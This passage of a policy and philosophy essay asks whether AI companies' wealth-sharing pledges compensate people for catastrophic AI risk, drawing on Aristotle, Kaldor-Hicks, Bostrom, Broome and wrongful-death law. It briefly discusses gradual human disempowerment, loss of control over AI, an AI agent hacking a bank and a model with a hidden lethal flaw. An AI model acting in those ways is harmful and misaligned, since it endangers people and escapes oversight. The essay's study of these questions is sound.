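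A government stake could also create a conflict of interest for regulators. A US fund that owned 5% of OpenAI would gain or lose $5 billion whenever the company's value rose or fell by $100 billion. Officials considering whether to delay a dangerous product would then have to weigh public safety against possible losses to the fund. Oil-producing states face a similar conflict when they regulate companies whose profits pay for public services. A fund that owned shares in a broad range of companies could still share the gains from AI, while leaving the government less dependent on any one developer.

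## Whether the payment answers job loss or catastrophic risk

Compensation is for a particular loss. If a builder drops a beam on someone's car, paying the owner's overdue rent does not settle the matter unless the owner agrees to take the money in place of repairs. Similarly, if a company offers people money because AI may take their jobs, the money does not compensate them for the risk that AI will kill them.

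### Aristotle's two kinds of justice

This test depends on two kinds of justice that Aristotle distinguished in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Distributive justice concerns how a community divides money, honors and other goods among its members. Aristotle thought the shares should be proportional to merit, though he noted that people disagree about what merit is. If contribution is the measure, two partners who put 200 and 100 coins into a business should split a profit of 60 coins into 40 and 20.

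Corrective justice concerns what one person has done to another, regardless of either person's merit. If two people have ten coins each and one takes three from the other, a judge should move three coins back, whether a good man robbed a bad one or the reverse. Aristotle admitted that "gain" is an odd word for what an attacker gets by wounding someone. The word is less odd for what a company earns from an activity that endangers people.

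A claim to compensation for risk is corrective because a person in danger holds it against whoever endangered her, whereas a claim to a fair share of the wealth from AI is distributive.

Suppose Ruth is a retired nurse who lives on a pension, and her neighbor Paul is a translator who has lost his work to AI. If terrorists use AI to design and release a deadly virus, Ruth is in at least as much danger as Paul. A program for displaced workers would pay Paul but not Ruth. If Paul found another job, his payments would stop, although he would be in as much danger as before.

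Even Paul's claim may not be corrective. When a baker loses customers to a better baker, most people would say that nobody has wronged him and that his rival owes him nothing. The community may still owe him support as a matter of fair distribution. Exposing someone to a serious risk of death without asking is much easier to recognize as a wrong.

### The reasons the companies give

OpenAI also mentioned catastrophic dangers in the April 2026 paper that proposed a public wealth fund. In a passage quoted by Crews (2026) in *Welcome to the Machine*, OpenAI warned of economic disruption, misuse of AI in biology and cybersecurity, and "the loss of alignment or control over increasingly powerful systems". It wrote that without effective mitigation, "people will be harmed". In that passage, OpenAI proposed new institutions, technical safeguards and governance frameworks, but did not offer to pay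 people for being put in danger.

OpenAI gave other reasons for sharing wealth. Its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which introduces the paper, describes the company's ideas as ways to "expand opportunity, share prosperity, and build resilient institutions". The wealth fund would cover "every citizen", including people with no investments, so Ruth would qualify. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* presents it as an answer to a widening gap between workers and those who "own the robots". The Decoder reported that OpenAI also recommended higher capital gains taxes for top earners and trials of a four-day week without a pay cut.

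OpenAI kept the two subjects apart again in August, when it awarded grants to 14 projects. Its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists nine under building a more open economy and five under building a more resilient society. The projects on sharing AI's gains are in the first group. One is from the Windfall Trust, an organization that has the same name as the body O'Keefe and colleagues proposed. The second group includes projects on biological risks and on AI systems that improve themselves beyond human control. None of the project descriptions mentions what a company might owe people for exposing them to those dangers.

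Anthropic also treats job loss and catastrophic risk separately. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* introduced two sets of proposals as "two sides of the same challenge". The Advanced AI Framework deals with catastrophic risks and recommends measures such as independent evaluation and government power to block dangerous releases. The *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) deals with jobs and income and does not mention catastrophic risk. When Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund in October, it listed AI safety among the research it does inside the company and gave instability for workers as its example for the fund.

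This division makes sense as policy, but it leaves open what a company owes for the danger that remains.

Anthropic came closest to admitting a debt near the end of its economic framework, where it wrote, "If AI companies generate transformative returns, they have an obligation" to make sure those returns are broadly shared. That obligation depends on how much the companies earn, not on whom they endanger. On a separate page of policy ideas that are not necessarily its own positions, Anthropic raised the possibility of taxing automation to offset "negative externalities imposed on displaced workers". An externality is a cost that falls on someone outside a deal, so this is closer to compensation, but the cost is still lost work.

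Senator Sanders's proposed tax on AI stock is meant to compensate people for a loss other than job loss or catastrophic risk. According to Cousins (2026), in *Artificial intelligence IPOs shift the paradigm*, Sanders and economists who support the tax argue that companies built their models from people's writing, art and data without permission or payment. The tax would create a $7 trillion fund and distribute 5% of its value each year, which is $350 billion, or roughly $1,000 for each American. If Sanders is right, the money would repay people for what the companies took, so the companies could not also count it as payment for putting people at risk.

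### Anthropic's economic program

The $200 million that Anthropic committed in June is for studying remedies, not for paying people's losses. In Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026), the company said it wants to learn which programs could make the economy more resilient, spread the benefits of AI and limit the harm from disruption. It will give priority to research on:

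- how employers introduce AI, and who gains when they do;
- retraining, job placement and the loss of entry-level work;
- income support for people who may be out of work for a long time;
- ways to give workers a stake in AI's growth before they lose their jobs;
- public investment, for example in teaching, libraries and community health.

Most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, so the program could fund roughly seven to 40 projects. Only universities, research institutes and nonprofits with experience running large field experiments can apply. Anthropic is willing to fund trials of long-term basic incomes and guaranteed jobs, so some people might receive money, but researchers would choose them for their value to the research. The results could eventually help far more people if governments acted on them.

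Governments would have to pay for most of what Anthropic recommends, although the company says it is willing to help. At about 5% unemployment, it recommends expanding investment accounts and training. At about 10%, it recommends extending unemployment insurance and adding payments for basic needs. If unemployment rose above its historical peaks, governments might need to replace the incomes of a large part of the workforce, perhaps through a basic income or a public fund. Fortune reported that Dario Amodei has suggested taxes on "relevant companies" as one way to finance a basic income.

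### Signs of a mistaken substitution

These are reasonable ways to help people through unemployment. They become misleading only if someone presents them as payment for catastrophic risk. Several features give the substitution away:

1. People qualify by losing a job. Anthropic's payments for basic needs would go to workers who had used up their unemployment insurance and to new job seekers who could not find work. Ruth is neither.
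2. The amount depends on wages. Unemployment insurance usually pays more to people who earned more, so a lawyer would get more than a cleaner whose life was in equal danger. Anthropic would move everyone toward a common minimum if unemployment lasted for years.
3. Payment stops when people return to work. Anthropic would withdraw temporary support as the job market recovered, even if companies were releasing more dangerous models at the time.
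4. The level of danger makes no difference. Anthropic would use the unemployment rate as the main trigger. If a company doubled the chance of a catastrophe without affecting employment, nobody would receive anything more.

| Proposal | Requires job loss? | Depends on wages? | Stops with a new job? | Rises with the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer unemployment insurance | Yes | Yes, at first | Yes | No |
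| Wage insurance | Yes | Yes | No, it tops up a lower-paid job for a limited time | No |
| Universal investment accounts | No, but workers most exposed to AI come first | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | No | No | No | No |
| Sanders's fund | No | No | No | No |

The last three proposals are better candidates because they do not depend on anyone's employment. The investment accounts could hold shares in AI companies. But Anthropic's plan for the accounts starts with children, young adults and workers in exposed occupations, and eventually extends to "all working-age adults", so Ruth, who is retired, might never get one.

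None of the five would pay more if AI became more dangerous. A universal payment could still be large enough to cover what a company owes for risk, even if the money was first set aside for something else. But the same dollar cannot pay two debts. Suppose Ruth's fair share of the gains from AI is $2,000 a year, and a further $500 would compensate her for the risk. If she receives $2,000, she is still owed $500.

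Anthropic has accepted an obligation to share very large returns, so it cannot easily count the whole $2,000 as compensation for the risk. It would first have to show that it was giving people more than that obligation required. A company that denied owing anyone a share of its gains could try to count the full amount.

### When losing work is the catastrophe

Job loss and catastrophic risk are harder to separate if people could lose control of their future because nobody needs their work. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues introduced this idea in 2025 as "gradual disempowerment", according to a later critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). They argued that people could lose influence through small improvements in AI, even if no AI system tried to seize power, because machines would become better or cheaper than people at almost everything society needs, including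 work, decision-making, art and companionship.

Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Both therefore have a reason to treat people reasonably well, and people have something they can withhold. If AI did the work and AI companies paid most of the taxes, that reason would weaken. Ruth has no job to lose, but she would be at risk too, because her pension and medical care depend on institutions that might no longer need to listen to people like her.

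*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one possible path to catastrophe, in which companies adopt AI widely and people lose their jobs and can no longer afford what they need to survive. It concludes that managing this risk would include meeting people's social and economic needs. On this account, a dividend could help prevent this kind of catastrophe as well as share wealth.

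Critics doubt parts of the story. *Why do we need social singularity?* points out that such scenarios assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. Governments might interrupt it, and Anthropic itself says it would support rules to slow job losses if unemployment reached about 10%. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that wages would disappear but finds the economic argument unconvincing as it stands, because people would still own capital that brought in a large income, though it acknowledges that only a small fraction of people would own this capital. A public fund could address that problem by making everyone an owner.

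### Cash without control

A cash dividend would do much more to prevent destitution than to preserve people's power, because people who live on a dividend have no labor to withhold in a strike. *Automation and political power* argues that people who depend entirely on a basic income are easy to control, because whoever pays it can threaten to cut it off. *The blind spot in AI distribution debates* adds that people could keep their incomes and still lose the ability to start projects and solve problems without relying on a few dominant firms. It tentatively suggests giving everyone access to AI and computing power as well as money. A commentary in Arab News similarly criticizes Sam Altman for wanting governments to share the returns from AI but not control of OpenAI or ownership of the infrastructure.

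A legal right to a share of the profits would be more secure than a payment that a company could stop. But people would need courts and governments to enforce that right, and in the scenario Kulveit and colleagues feared, those institutions would gradually stop serving them. This right would therefore offer the most protection if people acquired it while they still had political power and used that power to defend it.

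Even secure ownership might not keep people in control. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, compares future human investors to Europe's landowning aristocrats. The aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began, but they lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years. Most of the growth came from factories and railways, which newcomers often owned. Beren expects AI to create new kinds of capital too, and thinks investors would struggle to buy a share of every new business or to supervise managers who knew far more than they did.

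If a fraction *l* of the wealth goes to newcomers in each round of growth, the original owners' share after *n* rounds is (1 − *l*)ⁿ. If *l* is 10% and the economy doubles each round, then after ten rounds the original owners hold about 35% of an economy 1,024 times as large. They are more than 350 times richer but no longer own most of the economy. Beren thinks people might live in great abundance while losing control in this way, and that their political power would probably outlast their economic power. He proposes preventing AI systems from becoming independent economic actors, rather than spreading ownership more widely.

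The comparison is less discouraging for a public fund than for private investors. Aristocrats had to guess which new industries would succeed, whereas a government could require every large AI company to give it some shares. The companies' own pledges don't offer this protection. If the public owned 5% of Anthropic and another company came to dominate the economy, that stake would preserve little of anyone's influence. The shares in Anthropic's fund also carry almost no votes, so they would give people income without a say in how the company uses AI.

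Ownership would not help at all in a sudden catastrophe. Shares in an AI company would not protect Ruth from a virus.

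## Whether those at risk are those who would be paid

OpenAI's proposed public wealth fund would cover Ruth because she is an American citizen. If she were a retired nurse in Kenya, an engineered virus would endanger her just as much, but the fund would pay her nothing. A reader can find gaps like this by listing the people a company endangers and checking which of them could not receive its money.

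### The two lists

An AI catastrophe could threaten everyone alive, so the people at risk include adults and children in every country. They also include people not yet born who would grow up in the aftermath if humanity survived. People who would never exist because of human extinction raise a separate problem.

Smaller catastrophes would probably hit some countries much harder than others. An outbreak that one country contained might devastate another. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said in November 2026 that countries' ability to manage AI risks "remains deeply unequal", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

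The list of people who would be paid should follow the terms of each scheme, not what its sponsors hope to do later. Everyone on that list is also at risk, so the main things to check are which people at risk are left out and how unevenly the rest would share the money.

| People in danger | What they could receive |
|---|---|
| AI companies' investors and employees | Gains on their own shares |
| Other Americans, including children | About $1,000 a year if Congress passed Sanders's bill, a share in OpenAI's proposed wealth fund, and help from American nonprofits |
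| People in other countries | The results of published research, and grants or payments if a foundation, a donor or Anthropic's board chooses them |
| People born after a disaster | Income from a fund, if one survives and has not spent its capital |

About 345 million of the world's 8.3 billion people live in the United States, so a payment to every American would miss about 24 of every 25 people at risk. If the whole world shared the $350 billion a year from Sanders's fund, each person would get about $42 a year. The 5% stake that OpenAI reportedly offered, worth about $43 billion, would come to about $125 for each American or $5 for each person on Earth.

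A government can reasonably put its own citizens first when it spends tax money, but compensation for harm is owed to everyone harmed. If a factory poisons a river on a border, it owes compensation to the villagers on both sides.

### When the winners could pay but don't

The total gains from AI may be so large that any mismatch between the people at risk and the people who would be paid seems unimportant. Economists often compare total gains and losses with a test that Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if the people who gain from it could compensate everyone who loses and still be better off, even if they never pay.

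Suppose that AI is worth $10 trillion to Americans and imposes expected losses of $2 trillion on everyone else. It passes Kaldor's compensation test because Americans could pay the others $2 trillion and still have $8 trillion, even if they actually pay nothing. Kaldor thought that whether to pay the losers was a political question on which economists had no special authority.

The economist Amartya Sen saw a dilemma in asking whether the winners could afford to compensate the losers. The question is unnecessary if the winners do pay, since nobody has then lost, and if they don't, their ability to pay is little comfort to the losers.

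Hicks gave a better defense of the compensation test, arguing that if a society applied it to many decisions, almost everyone would probably gain in the long run because the losers from one decision would win from another. This is plausible for railways and tariffs but less so for AI risk, because people in countries without AI companies could lose repeatedly, and a catastrophe might leave no later decisions to make up for it. A company that points to AI's enormous total benefits has shown, at most, that it could afford to compensate people.

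### What the same payment does for different people

Even if everyone in danger received the same payment, it would help some much more than others. The political philosopher Robert Goodin distinguished two kinds of compensation in "Theories of Compensation" (1989). One gives people new means to pursue the same ends, and the other offers them different ends. If a reservoir floods a family's farm, similar land nearby lets them go on farming. An apartment in the city and a large sum of money might leave them just as satisfied, but with a different life. Goodin considered the second kind inferior even when people end up equally content.

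For people exposed to AI risk, the most obvious end is staying alive. Suppose AI adds one percentage point to a woman's chance of dying in the next ten years. If she has heart disease, a new drug that lowers that chance by one point restores her original chance of survival, so it is compensation of Goodin's first kind. Cash could do the same for a poor family that spends it on mosquito nets and a doctor.

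A healthy ten-year-old in Switzerland has well under a 1% chance of dying from ordinary causes in the next ten years, so no drug could lower that chance by a whole percentage point. Apart from making AI itself safer, a company could compensate this child only with something other than a lower risk of death, such as money for pleasures and plans.

The same payment also helps a poor person more than a rich one. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, note that one person in ten lives on less than $3 a day. An extra $1,000 a year would nearly double an income of $3 a day, whereas an American with a $60,000 salary earns that much in about a week. But that would not justify a company paying poor people less than it owes them.

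### Why an old person may gain where a child loses

The benefits of AI itself would also be unequal. In his paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom acknowledges that the best time to launch differs from person to person. Other things being equal, people who are old, ill or poor should want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time left to wait.

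His simplest model shows why. Suppose a person has *L* years left and a successful AI would add 20. Accepting a risk *x* of immediate death increases her life expectancy only if *x* is less than 20 / (*L* + 20). The table also gives the limits for his 1,400-year case. The figures for years left are illustrative, except for 40, which is his average.

| Person | Years left without AI | Highest risk worth taking for 20 extra years | Highest risk worth taking for a 1,400-year life |
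|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy child | 75 | 21% | 95% |
| Average person | 40 | 33% | 97% |
| 80-year-old | 8 | 71% | 99% |
| Person with a terminal illness | 1 | 95% | 99.9% |

With a 40% risk and a gain of 20 years, the 80-year-old's life expectancy would rise from 8 years to about 17, while the child's would fall from 75 to 57. If everyone could expect to live 1,400 years, the gamble would raise life expectancy for both, and the difference between them would almost disappear.

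If waiting makes AI safer, an old person can have good reason to want a launch that a child has good reason to refuse. Suppose a company could launch now with a 20% risk of killing everyone, or in 20 years with a 5% risk. An 80-year-old has perhaps a one-in-twenty chance of living that long, so her chance of benefiting would fall from 80% to about 5% if the company waited. A healthy ten-year-old in a rich country is almost certain to live another 20 years, so his chance would rise from 80% to about 94%.

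Bostrom also argues from fairness that if the interests of people who are worse off should count for more, this favors launching sooner, since he thinks the old and the sick are worse off in having the least time left. He considers the opposite view, that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer adds little, which would favor children. He cites a study against this view, in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it does not show that their claim to more years outweighs a child's claim to grow up.

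Bostrom also argues that poor people would gain from an earlier launch because they have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations. This holds only if the new medicine reaches them. He leaves aside whether citizens of the leading AI countries would benefit more than everyone else, and a poor person's case for taking the gamble depends on the answer.

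Critics have objected to the whole approach. Häggström was 58 when he replied to the paper, so he had fewer years to lose than a child. He called the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. Another critic, on the forum LessWrong, objected that counting years of life leaves out other things people want, such as happy lives for their children and a world that does not end. Bostrom answered that he was examining one part of a more complex view and would not endorse that part as the whole truth.

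In the paper, he suggests that concern for relatives might roughly cancel out, since grandparents want their grandchildren to be safe and the young want their grandparents to live. I doubt that the two are equally strong, because many grandparents would give up years of their own lives to spare a grandchild a serious risk of death. Even if they are, a grandmother's extra years only raise the total benefit, as the winners' gains do in the Kaldor-Hicks test, and do not compensate a child for the danger.

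### Proposals to include the whole world

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh offer the fullest recent argument for including everyone. Both work at Google DeepMind, though the paper represents only their own views. They hold that every person has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, and give five reasons:

- People have human rights to basic goods, such as health and education, that technology can help to provide.
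- Developers can do enormous good at a cost that is small by comparison.
- It is unfair that people's prospects depend so heavily on where they happen to be born.
- Inventors use knowledge that people all over the world have built up and still help to sustain.
- The rules of the global economy are unjust, and developers who profit from it share responsibility for putting that right.

None of these reasons depends on AI being dangerous, so they support redistribution more directly than repayment. The first also stops applying once a person's basic needs are met, even though she would still be in danger. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention risk only in a list of further arguments, where they say, without developing the point, that payment is "potentially owed to those affected".

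They are open to many ways of sharing the benefits, including free access, ordinary markets with affordable prices, and a trust for all living people like the one O'Keefe and colleagues proposed. But they insist that people must be able to use the benefits in practice. Two billion people have no internet access, so a free chatbot would not directly help them.

The United Nations has a smaller proposal. In *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony* (February 2026), Guterres called for a $3 billion Global Fund on AI to help developing countries acquire skills, data and affordable computing power. That is about 36 cents for each person on Earth, and about 4% of what the shares in Anthropic's fund were worth in November. The Global Fund was still a proposal when Guterres spoke at a summit in Barbados in November, a few weeks before the end of his term. According to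 Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), participants there also proposed regional pools of AI chips that several countries could share.

Raising the money may be difficult even at this scale. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) relies on voluntary contributions. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* lists options including bonds backed by donors' future pledges, debt forgiveness for countries that invest in AI skills, and gifts from cryptocurrency exchanges. Even established funds struggle to raise voluntary money. Health Policy Watch's *Global Fund Faces $5bn Shortfall as France Slashes Support, EU Delays Pledge* reported that the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria faced a $5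 billion shortfall and that France had cut its contribution by 58%.

Many of the countries that most need help are also the least prepared to use it. According to the United Nations, 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy in 2024, compared with 59% of all member states. Countries at the lowest level of readiness often lack reliable electricity, internet connections and trained staff. Private investors expect poor returns there, so the first steps would probably depend on aid or local taxes.

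Paying individuals directly would avoid some of these problems but create others. Many people have no bank account or identity papers, and a parent or guardian would have to hold a child's money. Mobile phone payments have made small transfers much easier in parts of Africa, but if each person were due only $5, finding and paying them could cost much of that amount.

There is political resistance too. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council in September that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A voluntary fund could operate without global governance, but governments would have to agree on who pays a compulsory charge on AI companies.

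Countries could instead bargain with AI companies as customers. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed at the November summit that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. She also wanted the power to cut off a company's models in an emergency, which she said had to be "a condition of the sale", allAfrica reported. A small country has little leverage alone, but a group might have more.

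### The benefits that already cross borders

A company could reply that people abroad already benefit from AI without any special fund. Many can use a chatbot for free, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that markets have spread some consumer AI quickly around the world. Researchers anywhere can build on published results, and a drug discovered in California may eventually save lives in Lagos.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give two historical examples of how much an inventor's choices affect who benefits from an invention. In the 1600s, the Chamberlen family of London developed forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births, and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. In 1959 an engineer at Volvo invented the modern three-point seat belt, and the company let other manufacturers use the design without paying royalties. By current estimates, the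 belt has saved at least 250,000 lives in the United States alone. An AI company that released a lifesaving drug without charging royalties might do more for people abroad than it would by giving them a small cash payment.

The free services available now are spread much less evenly than the catastrophic risk. A UN scientific panel found that models still perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles, allAfrica reported. Someone who speaks one of these languages or has no internet connection faces the same catastrophic risk as an engineer in San Francisco but gets much less from these services.

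Many of these benefits also come from ordinary trade. A customer who pays $20 for a service worth $50 to her is $30 better off, but she would normally expect the same gain from a company that had never endangered her. A free service is more plausibly repayment, particularly if the company provides it at a loss to people who would otherwise have nothing as good. Even then, it could count only toward what the company owes the people who use it.

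## Whether extinction can be compensated

Even a fund that covered everyone on Earth could help people only while they were alive. If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to receive the money. Set out in steps, the problem is:

1. To compensate someone for a loss is to make that person better off in a way that offsets it.
2. After extinction, nobody exists whom a payment could make better off.
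3. So no payment made after extinction can compensate anyone for it.

The conclusion applies only to payments made afterward, so a company might avoid it by paying people beforehand. The argument also depends on the assumptions that the dead have lost something and that money can't benefit a person after she dies. Philosophers and lawyers have disputed both assumptions, mostly by considering the death of one person.

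### Whether the dead have lost anything

Epicurus argued in his *Letter to Menoeceus* that "death is nothing to us", because good and bad require awareness and death ends awareness. He also argued that no one exists at the same time as their own death. If he was right, a company that killed everyone instantly and painlessly would harm nobody, and there would be no loss to compensate.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) reconstructs the argument as assuming that only pleasant and painful experiences are good or bad in themselves, and that anything else is bad for a person only if it causes her bad experiences. But an anesthetic is good for a surgical patient because it prevents pain, even though it gives her no pleasure. Similarly, a drug that kept a woman unconscious throughout her daughter's wedding would be bad for her because of the joy she missed.

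Nagel (1970), in *Death*, argued that death is bad because it deprives people of the life they would have had. He also argued that people can suffer a misfortune without noticing it. He imagined an intelligent man whose brain injury leaves him like a contented infant, with someone to look after him. The man does not mind, but most people would think something terrible has happened to him, because of what he was and could still have been.

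On this view, the size of the loss depends on the life the person would have had. Broome (2005) argues in *Should We Value Population?* that the harm of dying now is the difference between how good your whole life will be if you go on living and how good it will be if you die. Epicurus was right that it is hard to say when this harm happens, but Broome (2008) replied in *What is your life worth?* that death "may harm you, even though it harms you at no time". Broome's reply seems more believable than the idea that a painless murder takes nothing from its victim.

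### What the law pays after a death

Courts routinely award money for deaths, but most of it does not replace what the dead person lost. Posner and Sunstein (2004), in *Dollars and Death*, explain that the old common law gave no damages for wrongful death. In the nineteenth century, many American states passed laws allowing them. Some laws let dependents recover the support they had lost, and others let the victim's estate recover losses from before the death, such as medical bills.

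As of 2004, only Arkansas, Connecticut, Hawaii, New Hampshire and New Mexico allowed damages for the victim's own loss of the pleasures of life. In other states, if someone with no future income, spouse or dependents died without pain, damages under the formal rules would normally cover funeral expenses at most. Posner and Sunstein note that this group includes old people who live off their savings. Juries often award more than the rules imply, but the rules treat a death mainly as a loss to other people.

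Pressman (2021), in *Hedonic-Loss Damages That Optimally Deter*, accepts that it might be right to leave out the victim's lost happiness if damages are meant to repair a loss, since the dead arguably cannot be compensated. Pressman objects that leaving it out sets damages for killing too low, so people take too little care. This is a good reason to charge whoever caused a death, whether or not the victim receives anything. But such damages give a company no extra reason to avoid extinction, because nobody would be left to collect them.

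In *Lost Life and Life Projects*, Sean Hannon Williams (2012) suggests a way to compensate the dead for their own sake. Courts could award money to the victim's estate, and her will could direct it to the projects she cared about most. If Ruth, the retired nurse, had spent ten years building up a free clinic, damages for her death could keep it open. This idea gets some support from Nagel, who thought that breaking a promise to a dying man injures him even though he will never know.

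In a 2013 review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Gregory Keating called the proposal plausible and probably an improvement on current law. But he compared living one's own life to physical exercise, which nobody else can do for you. Even if the clinic stayed open, Ruth would not be there to run it.

If Williams is right, compensation does not always need a living recipient, but it still needs someone to carry out the dead person's wishes. Extinction would leave no heirs to inherit, no judge to read the will and no patients for the clinic. A few wishes might still be fulfilled. Someone who most wanted to protect a forest could, in principle, leave money for machines to guard it. But most people's projects involve other people and would end with them.

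Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that everyone alive today will die even if humanity goes on. In that case, though, other people will survive them. Survivors now receive most of the compensation for a death, so extinction removes even the imperfect remedies that the law offers.

### Paying for the danger in advance

A company could instead pay people while they are alive, as employers do when they pay extra for dangerous work. Suppose a roofer gets $600 more a year for a job that adds a one-in-10,000 chance of death. She can spend the money whether or not she ever falls. The argument that extinction leaves no one to compensate does not rule out such payments, but the extra pay works for the roofer only because of how her deal is arranged.

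A worker paid for dangerous work agrees to the price before she climbs the ladder. An AI company that started paying today would be too late to agree on a price beforehand for the systems it has already built, although it could still pay for future dangers. It would have to keep paying, since each new and more dangerous system exposes people again.

The roofer can also turn the job down, which may cost her income she badly needs but keeps her off the roof. If Ruth sent back a check from an AI company, she would be in exactly the same danger with less money. Cashing it would therefore not show that she agreed to the risk or thought the price was fair. Refusing would protect her only if it made the company stop. A vote could give people that power collectively, but no payment scheme could give it to each person individually.

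Finally, the roofer can enjoy the money before an accident happens. This matters because, as Broome (2022) explains in *How to value a person's life*, a person becomes less likely to live to spend the money as her chance of death rises, so each dollar is worth less to her. She therefore needs more than twice as much to accept twice the risk.

Suppose the rest of a woman's life is worth 100 units to her, and she faces a chance *p* of losing all of it. If she can enjoy a payment before the danger comes, it has to be worth 100*p* units to offset the risk. If she can enjoy it only after surviving, it has to be worth 100*p* / (1 − *p*) units.

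| Chance of death | Benefit needed if she enjoys it beforehand | Benefit needed if she must survive to enjoy it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1.01 |
| 10% | 10 | 11.1 |
| 50% | 50 | 100 |
| 90% | 90 | 900 |
| 100% | 100 | No amount is enough |

For small risks, the two columns are almost the same. A company could therefore correctly argue that, for the gamble as a whole, a promise of future profits is nearly as good as cash if the danger is low and people can rely on the promise. But a bigger prize for survivors does nothing for people if the gamble goes wrong. A person who dies waiting for a share of AI profits has received nothing, unlike the roofer, who had the use of her $600 before she fell.

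Most of the money in the companies' pledges is of this second kind. A windfall clause pays little until profits are enormous, and the OpenAI Foundation cannot receive more shares from its warrant before 2040. The shares in Anthropic's fund already have a market price, but Ruth does not own them and so cannot sell them. Even a universal investment account would not help a ten-year-old who died at 15 if he could not withdraw the money until he was 18.

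Shares could meet the condition if a company gave them to people directly and let them sell immediately. Ruth could then spend the proceeds on a trip to see her sister. But she would need a buyer, who would have to give up some of their own spending and would lose everything if the catastrophe came. So this could not work for everyone on Earth. For everyone to benefit beforehand, a company would have to provide cash or useful services now, at its owners' expense.

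### Broome's sealed box

Advance payment has a deeper problem, which Broome (1978) raised in *Trying to Value a Life*, a critique of how governments price deaths. Economists had proposed measuring a loss by the smallest sum the person would accept for it. Broome considered someone who will die immediately and cannot leave money to anyone. No finite sum would be enough, because that person could never use it.

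A father might accept certain death in return for enough money to secure his children's future. Broome excluded such gifts to keep the case simple, but extinction would make them impossible because the children would die too.

The economist E. J. Mishan had tried to avoid infinite prices by valuing each person's risk of death instead of the deaths themselves. Most people will accept a modest sum for a small risk. Broome thought that this took unfair advantage of their ignorance, and gave several examples:

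- A computer has put the names of the people whom a project will kill in a sealed box. If officials opened the box, those people would refuse any sum. The officials leave it closed and approve the project.
- One project will kill a known person, and another will kill a thousand people whom nobody can yet identify. Mishan's method favors the project that kills a thousand.
- People ignore a one-in-ten-million chance of death and ask nothing for it. A country of 50 million could then kill five people at random and count the cost as zero.

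Broome argued that in each case the government knows that somebody will die and that no payment would satisfy that person. The loss is just as large when the government doesn't know who will die.

Broome's objection is weaker against a single small risk of extinction than against a project that is sure to kill a few people. If the risk is 1%, there is a 99% chance that nobody dies from it and everyone keeps the money. People who lose a fair bet would also have refused it had they known the result, but this does not make the bet unfair.

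It becomes stronger if the developer could find out more. Suppose a finished AI model already has a hidden flaw that will lead it to kill everyone once it is widely used. The danger looks like a matter of chance only because nobody has found the flaw. A developer that skipped a test that might reveal the flaw, and paid people based on the average odds, would be acting much like the officials who left the box closed.

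The objection is also stronger when the risk is repeated. If a company took a separate 1% risk of extinction with each of 100 systems, the chance of surviving them all would be about 37%. By accepting compensation that seemed fair for each system, people would have accepted a total risk that many of them would have refused.

Small chances of extinction are also easy to undervalue. In his 2022 lecture, Broome argued that a risk is as bad as the possible harm multiplied by its probability. By that measure, a one-in-ten-million chance of killing all 8.3 billion people is as bad as 830 deaths, before counting anything else that extinction would destroy. Yet people might ask for no compensation for bearing that risk. Linnerooth observed in *Murdering Statistical Lives . . . ?* that the public seems to prefer rescuing known people in immediate danger, such as a trapped coal miner, to preventing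 future deaths among strangers.

Broome did not conclude that a life is infinitely valuable or that every project that kills someone is wrong. He pointed out that if no number of roses could make up for a day of rain, that would show that roses are a poor measure of a dry day's value, not that a dry day is infinitely valuable. A project that saves millions from great suffering could be worth doing even if it kills someone. By the same reasoning, the benefits of AI might justify some risk of extinction, but its developers could not claim that payment had left everyone unharmed.

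### People who would never be born

Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born. They could vastly outnumber the people alive today, so a debt to them could be enormous. But it is unclear whether they can be owed anything, because a loss needs someone to suffer it and they would never exist. Nagel remarked that Beethoven's childlessness might be sad for Beethoven or for the world, but was no misfortune for the children he never had.

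Nagel also noted that a person could not have been born much earlier than he was, because a child born then would have been someone else. The philosopher Derek Parfit called one consequence of this the non-identity problem. Large changes to society affect who has children together and when, and so, eventually, who exists. Suppose AI causes a disaster that humanity survives, and a woman named Ada is born into the ruins a century later. Without AI, her parents would probably never have met. If her life is still worth living, it is hard to say that AI has made her worse off.

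According to person-affecting views, one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for someone. On a strict version, Ada has no complaint about the disaster if she would not have existed without it. Many people find this hard to accept, and some would say that a developer can still wrong her by leaving her a damaged world. She could at least receive money if a fund survived, which is impossible for people whom extinction would prevent from existing.

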